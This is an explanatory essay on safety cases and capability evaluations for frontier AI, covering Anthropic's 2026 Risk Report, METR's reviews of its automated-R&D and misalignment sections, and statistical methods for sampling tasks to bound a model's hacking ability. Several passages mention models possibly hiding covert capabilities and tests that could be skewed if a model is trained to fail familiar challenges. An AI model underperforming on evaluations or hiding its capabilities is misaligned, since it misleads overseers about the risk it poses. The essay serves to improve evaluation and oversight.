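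Anthropic faced the same problem in its August report. Its best task-based tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to set a limit on that ability. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk, but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated the threshold for automated AI research. A developer may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but readers then can't directly compare the new result with the old one.

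METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a model can be above a warning threshold and still be far from causing a catastrophe. But the second conclusion means Anthropic could no longer base its case on the models being clearly below the threshold.

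METR had unusually good access for this work, including a private version of the report, but outsiders can't check much of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Evidence closer to real research has thus replaced saturated benchmarks, but it is harder to interpret and mostly secret.

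*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For an AI model, maintaining it includes checking whether the tasks can still reveal a limit to what the model can do.

### What METR's review puts on the capability evidence

In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher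 risk.

The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. If an evaluator puts the probability of each condition at 10%, given that the earlier ones hold, the risk is 0.1%. If better tests then raised the first probability to 60%, the risk would still be only 0.6%. An error in the capability evidence matters much more when limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

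Now suppose the evidence on alignment and safeguards is too weak to justify putting the probability of failure below 50% for either. The risk is then 2.5% when the chance of dangerous capability is 10%, and 15% when it is 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who accepts METR's reasoning should examine the capability tests most closely. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

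### Which way does each kind of selection err?

An inability argument is too cautious when the test score is higher than the model's success rate on the real steps, and the developer may then add safeguards that the model doesn't need yet. If the score is lower than that rate, the developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards. The bias formula gives the size of the error, but the data it requires usually don't exist. The direction of the error is often easier to guess.

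| Selection | Usual error in the score | Effect on an inability argument | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | Too high | Cautious | Real targets have more weaknesses than the one the task's writer planted |
| Short tasks | Too high | Cautious | Real attackers can retry steps that the test allows only once |
| Public tasks | Too high | Cautious | Attackers can train the model on private data |
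| Tasks a program can score | Too high | Cautious | The program rejects valid solutions or misses other successes |
| Harmless proxies | Either | Cautious only if they are easier than the real step | |
| Tasks that earlier models failed | Too low | Dangerous | |

Models score high on clean tasks because the instructions are complete and the tests are reliable. To see whether a model could improve a laboratory procedure, for example, OpenAI chose a standard reaction for joining pieces of DNA. The reaction runs in one tube at one temperature, has well-defined ingredients and produces a clear quantity to maximise. A model that did well on it might do much worse with living cells, which are harder to control. Failure on even this reaction would give a developer better evidence of inability.

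Results on short tasks overstate a model's ability to finish a long project if every step has to work. The error disappears when a person can join the steps together. An attacker who asks the model for help with ten short problems and does the rest alone relies only on the model's ability to do short tasks, which the benchmark measures.

Public tasks usually make a safety case more cautious by overstating the model's ability, since the model may have seen the solutions in training. However, Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Someone who fine-tunes a model on such data could make it more capable than an evaluator could with only public material.

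Automatically scored tasks err on the side of caution in a safety case when developers have trained their models heavily on such tasks, because the scores then tend to overstate what the models can do more generally. The scores can also be too low if the scoring program rejects correct solutions, as happened on many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. An ordinary software benchmark with this flaw makes a model look less useful, but the same flaw is dangerous in a safety case because it makes the model look safer than it is.

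Harmless proxies for dangerous tasks are the hardest to judge, because making a task harmless means changing it. The score will be too high if the change removes the most difficult part, and too low if it replaces a step the model would do well with one that depends on a person's manual skill. The low completion rates in the laboratory trial may partly reflect how hard the work was for beginners, however good the models' advice was.

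The overall direction of the error can also change as a benchmark develops. Early tests consist largely of short, clean, public tasks and mostly err on the side of caution. Once models solve these tasks, evaluators replace them with ones that models still fail. Each replacement makes the benchmark more useful for comparing models, but it also lowers models' scores and removes some of the margin that made failures convincing.

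### Easy proxies and weak evidence that adds up

Developers don't need a perfect sample of tasks if they can show that its errors overestimate the model's dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing the "easiest" threat models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't find a weakness when the evaluator tells it which file to look in, it is unlikely to find one in a whole system. *Safety Cases* similarly proposes testing easier versions of the dangerous task, so that the gap between the model's abilities and dangerous ones provides a margin of safety. It rates inability arguments as potentially strong if this margin is large enough.

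This is a good defence only until the model passes the easy tasks, which has now happened with virology questions. *Safety Cases* predicted this when it rated the argument's ability to scale to stronger models as weak. Developers whose models pass the easy tasks have to move to harder proxies, which may be harder than the real task.

"Easier" also has to mean easier for the model, and the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were a poor guide to what models find easier. The August 2026 rework of DeepMind's case raises the related objection that an AI may use strategies with no human counterpart. The part of a project that looks easy to an expert could be where the model is weakest, and the model might be able to avoid that part.

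Developers can also reply that a safety case doesn't have to rely on a single test. Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. An evaluator who starts at even odds and sees one negative result should put the chance that the model has the capability at 0.3/1.3, or 23%. If three such tests are independent, they all miss the capability only 2.7% of the time, and three negative results lower the chance to 2.6%.

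The calculation changes if the tests can fail for a shared reason. Suppose there's a 20% chance that they all use a scaffold too weak to reveal the capability. Otherwise, each test independently has a 12.5% chance of missing it. Each test still misses the capability 30% of the time overall, but all three miss it together about 20% of the time. After three negative results, there is then a 17% chance that the model has the capability, and even a thousand negative results would not noticeably lower that chance.

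Goemans and colleagues left the question of how to combine inadequate pieces of evidence to future research. The answer matters in DeepMind's case, where the conclusion about the model is wrong only if the model has both abilities. If each finding of inability has a 20% chance of being wrong, both are wrong 4% of the time when the errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always occur together. The August 2026 rework objects that both findings rest on the same method of testing proxy tasks. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that the stealth tests gave fewer independent pieces of evidence than there were tests.

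To judge whether several results together are stronger evidence than one, a reviewer can look for a single mistake that would explain all of them. Ten sets of hacking challenges with the same scaffold and token budget could all miss the same capability. So could tests from different organisations, if they all leave out a dangerous step because nobody can test it safely. An automated test and a randomized trial with human participants are less likely to miss the same capability, because they sample different tasks and use the model differently. But if the automated test gives the model no human help and the trial recruits only beginners, neither shows how much the model could help an experienced biologist.

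## How should tasks be sampled for a safety claim?

Developers can avoid some of the errors in an inability argument by deciding which tasks the claim covers, and drawing the test tasks at random from those, before seeing any scores. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model cannot do most of the work in a network intrusion, in which an attacker breaks into an organisation's computers and steals data.

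### Stating the claim

"Most of the work" could mean most of the steps or most of the hours. Listing the machines on a network may take a specialist ten minutes, while breaking into an unfamiliar program may take days. A model that does only the quick steps could complete 60% of the steps, but those steps might account for only 10% of the hours. If the developer chooses hours, the claim is that the steps the model completes account for less than 50% of the time a specialist would need for all the work.

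The evaluator measures the model without its safeguards, together with the scaffold and token budget that the attacker in the threat model could have. The facets, or conditions that can affect the score, include the task, the target network, the scaffold, the budget, the grader and the attempt. The evaluator fixes the scaffold and budget at the strongest setting a capable attacker could use, because the claim is about that attacker rather than the average user. Tasks and networks remain random facets, meaning that the evaluator samples them from a larger set, because the claim covers more of them than anyone can test.

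The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts the model gets. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time. Suppose two models each solve 40% of tasks on a single attempt. With three attempts, a model that always solves the same tasks still solves 40%, while one with a 40% chance on every task solves about 78%. An intruder can often try again, so in this example a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

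### Where the list of tasks comes from

Evaluators can build a sampling frame from several kinds of source, including occupational databases, which list what people do at work. OpenAI used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, when selecting occupations for GDPval. Such a database doesn't describe crimes, although penetration testers do similar work when they break into clients' systems with permission. Its entries are also broad, so one line about testing a system's security could cover thousands of different tasks.

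Logs of actual use show what people ask for and how often, so they can supply both the tasks and their weights. The questions in Arena-Hard, for example, come from what people typed into Chatbot Arena. But users soon stop asking for things that models can't do or refuse to do, and careful attackers avoid services that keep logs. For a claim about cyberattacks, security companies' reports on past intrusions are a better record, but they miss attacks that nobody noticed.

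An evaluator can also list the steps in a threat model, as AISI did for its 32-step attack on a simulated company. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, provides a ready-made list for intrusions. It leaves out techniques that nobody has reported, and it doesn't show how many hours each one takes.

Task generators fill in templates, such as Hively's item forms for arithmetic. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from Apple researchers, turns school mathematics problems into templates and changes the names and numbers. A similar program could assemble networks from lists of operating systems, software and weaknesses. The evaluator would know each network's chance of selection and could always generate new networks. But if the list of weaknesses had only twelve entries, even a thousand networks would test only those twelve weaknesses.

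These sources work best together. For the intrusion claim, ATT&CK can supply the steps, a generator can build networks to test them on, incident reports can show how common each step is, and penetration testers can estimate the hours.

### What weighting can repair

Evaluators usually divide a frame into *strata*, or groups of similar tasks, and sample from each separately. If a benchmark contains too many tasks from one stratum, weighting can correct the score.

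On the benchmark with 360 clean tasks and 40 messy ones, the model solved 80% of the clean tasks and 30% of the messy ones, for a score of 0.75. Messy tasks make up 70% of the domain, and weighting each group by its true share brings the score down to the correct 0.45. But the standard error rises from 0.02 to

√(0.3² × 0.8 × 0.2/360 + 0.7² × 0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.05

The 40 messy tasks carry 70% of the weight and account for 98% of the variance, so the 400 tasks are only as informative as about 95 drawn at random from the whole domain.

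The correction also requires the 40 messy tasks to be typical of messy tasks. If the developers picked the tidiest ones they could find, the weighted score is still too high. The evaluator needs to know the true share of messy tasks in the domain too. If that share were 60% instead of 70%, the estimate would be 0.50.

Weighting can't help if the benchmark has no messy tasks. The model's success rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%.

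An evaluator who plans ahead can do much better with the same number of tasks. With 120 clean and 280 messy tasks, the benchmark matches the domain and the standard error is 0.022, less than half of what weighting achieved. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the most precise division gives each stratum a number of tasks proportional to

share of the domain × standard deviation of scores within the stratum

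Here that means 109 clean and 291 messy tasks, which gives an estimate hardly more precise than matching the domain's mix of tasks would. The rule makes more difference when results vary much more in some strata than in others.

### Setting the numbers

For the intrusion claim, the evaluator can use the stages of an attack as strata. Each task starts with the earlier stages already complete, so a model that fails at one stage can still attempt the next.

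The evaluator first runs a pilot G-study with perhaps 50 random tasks and several models. NIST's mixed models can separate the sources of variation in this pilot. The evaluator can also use the pilot tasks to improve the scaffold and prompts, but should then exclude those tasks from the final score. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can overfit, which here would mean tuning the setup to the pilot tasks.

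Next, the evaluator decides how precise the test needs to be. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper bound will be below 50%. The standard error then has to be about

(0.50 − 0.40)/(1.645 + 0.84) ≈ 0.04

The D-study formulas give the number of tasks. With invented results from a pilot, Neyman's rule would divide them like this:

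| Stage | Share of the work | Success in the pilot | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the target | 15% | 80% | 17 |
| Getting in | 25% | 40% | 34 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 20% | 40% | 28 |
| Moving to other machines | 25% | 25% | 30 |
| Taking data out unnoticed | 15% | 20% | 17 |
| Total | 100% | 39% | 126 |

Without strata, the same precision would take about 149 tasks. The saving is modest, but strata also guarantee that the test covers every stage.

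The 126 tasks have to be independent, which would require a separate network for each. Building networks is expensive, so the evaluator might put three tasks on each one. If results on the same network have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, and the test needs about 200 tasks on 67 networks. Success rates from a small pilot are imprecise, so it makes sense to add some extra tasks.

The evaluator should draw more tasks than the test needs, perhaps 400 for a test that needs 200, and keep the extra 200 secret. The evaluator can use these if the score falls too close to the threshold, but should decide beforehand when to do so, because someone who keeps adding tasks until the upper bound drops below 50% will sometimes succeed by luck.

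### Reporting what was left out

Suppose the model scores 39% in the full test, so the upper bound is about 46%. The evaluator left out steps that take up 10% of the work, such as tricking employees by telephone, because they were too hard to test safely. If the model could do all of those steps, the upper bound for the whole intrusion would be

0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.51

The test therefore doesn't establish the original claim, even though the tested part is comfortably below the threshold. The developer can limit the claim to the tested steps, or give separate evidence that the model is bad at the others. Readers can make this calculation only if the report states how much work the frame leaves out. The evaluator should also publish results for each stage, because a low average can hide a stage at which the model nearly always succeeds.

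### What official bodies ask for

NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft says evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether a benchmark measures the capability directly or is only a proxy. They should also report uncertainty and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope.

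The Princeton comment notes that the draft recognises two sources of variation: randomness in the model's answers and the "hypothetical sampling of test items". The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which the model works. The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times and reporting how much its results vary between runs.

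Public comments on the draft closed at the end of March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, still cited the January draft in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its own first guide that month.

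Its guide comes closer to a sampling procedure. It tells evaluators to consider how well a benchmark covers the relevant tasks, to prefer varied tasks, and to use a power analysis to check that there are enough of them. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. However, the guide is for people who use existing benchmarks, so it doesn't cover how to build new ones. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves many questions about testing agents to other documents.

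According to the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions.

In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps its data hidden from model developers. Organisations submit private datasets, each with a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first tests involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos.

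Hidden data prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the tasks representative. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily their tests fit into the programme, which is a form of convenience sampling. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation might become possible once there are many datasets.

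Other official work focuses on particular uses or risks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

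### Dangers that are on nobody's list

No sampling frame is complete for a new kind of danger, and random selection can't pick a task that isn't in the frame. An evaluator can at least estimate how incomplete the frame is with *capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish.

Suppose two teams list ways into a network without consulting each other. The first team lists 40 routes, the second lists 50, and 25 routes are on both lists. The second team has found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all routes, there are 50/0.625 = 80 in total. The combined list has 65, so about 15 are missing.

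This estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar training tend to think of the same routes and overlook the same ones. A strategy that only an AI would think of wouldn't show up in the calculation. The method is therefore better at showing that a list has gaps than at showing that it is complete.

### Expensive tasks and familiar tasks

If an evaluator can't afford many long or messy tasks, an extension of Neyman's rule divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per task. Suppose a messy task costs nine times as much as a clean one. The benchmark with 360 clean and 40 messy tasks then costs as much as 720 clean ones. Spending the same money on 80 clean and 71 messy tasks would lower the standard error of the weighted score from 0.051 to 0.040.

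A few expensive tasks may also be enough if their stratum is small. If a model fails all ten tasks sampled at random from a stratum, the upper bound on its success rate there is 26%. A stratum that makes up 10% of the work would then add at most 2.6 percentage points to the overall success rate. If the stratum makes up half of the work, it could add up to 13 points, so ten tasks are far too few.

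Developers can learn which types of task evaluators use and train a model on them. Training it to solve these tasks usually makes it look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. Training it to refuse or fail familiar hacking challenges is riskier, because its score may fall much more than its ability to help with a real intrusion.

The secret reserve helps evaluators detect memorised answers, because they can check whether a later model scores higher on the old tasks than on the reserve. With 200 tasks in each set and a standard error of 4 points for each score, the difference has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so only a gap of more than about 11 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. This comparison also can't detect training on a general type of task, since both sets contain the same types. For that, evaluators need tasks that test the same steps in an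 unfamiliar format.

### Random draws and expert searches

Experts may find a dangerous ability much sooner than random sampling would. Suppose a model shows the ability on one task in 200. A random draw of 40 tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one such task. If one in 20 of the tasks an expert picks reveals the ability, 40 picks have an 87% chance of including at least one that does.

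It is less clear how well experts can guess where a model will succeed. The difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were a poor guide, and the Navy's experts favoured frequent tasks, which aren't necessarily the most informative. If an expert's guesses are no better than chance, the search has the same 18% chance of success as the random draw, and its failures still don't provide a valid bound.

A safety case can use random tasks to support the claim that the model completes less than half of the work, and an expert search to test whether the model is dangerously good at any particular step. If the experts find such a step, the claim about the average may still be true, but the developer can no longer conclude from it that the model is safe, because an attacker who can do the other steps may need help with only that one.

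The searchers should be free to try tasks outside the sampling frame, combine steps and change the scaffold as they learn what works. If they find nothing, the developer should report who searched, for how long and with what tools, so that readers can judge how much evidence that provides.

Expert-chosen tasks can also contribute to the estimate if they come from the frame. The evaluator puts them in a stratum of their own, tests all of them, and gives that stratum only its true share of the weight. Suppose a frame contains 2,000 tasks that each represent the same amount of work. Experts choose 20 of these, and the model solves 15. It also solves 54 of 180 tasks drawn at random from the other 1,980. Simply pooling the results gives 69 out of 200, or 34.5%. But the experts' tasks make up only 1% of the frame, so the correct estimate is

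0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 30%

The experts have to choose their tasks before anyone sees the model's results. If they picked tasks the model had already solved in the random draw, the remaining random tasks would make the model look weaker than it is.
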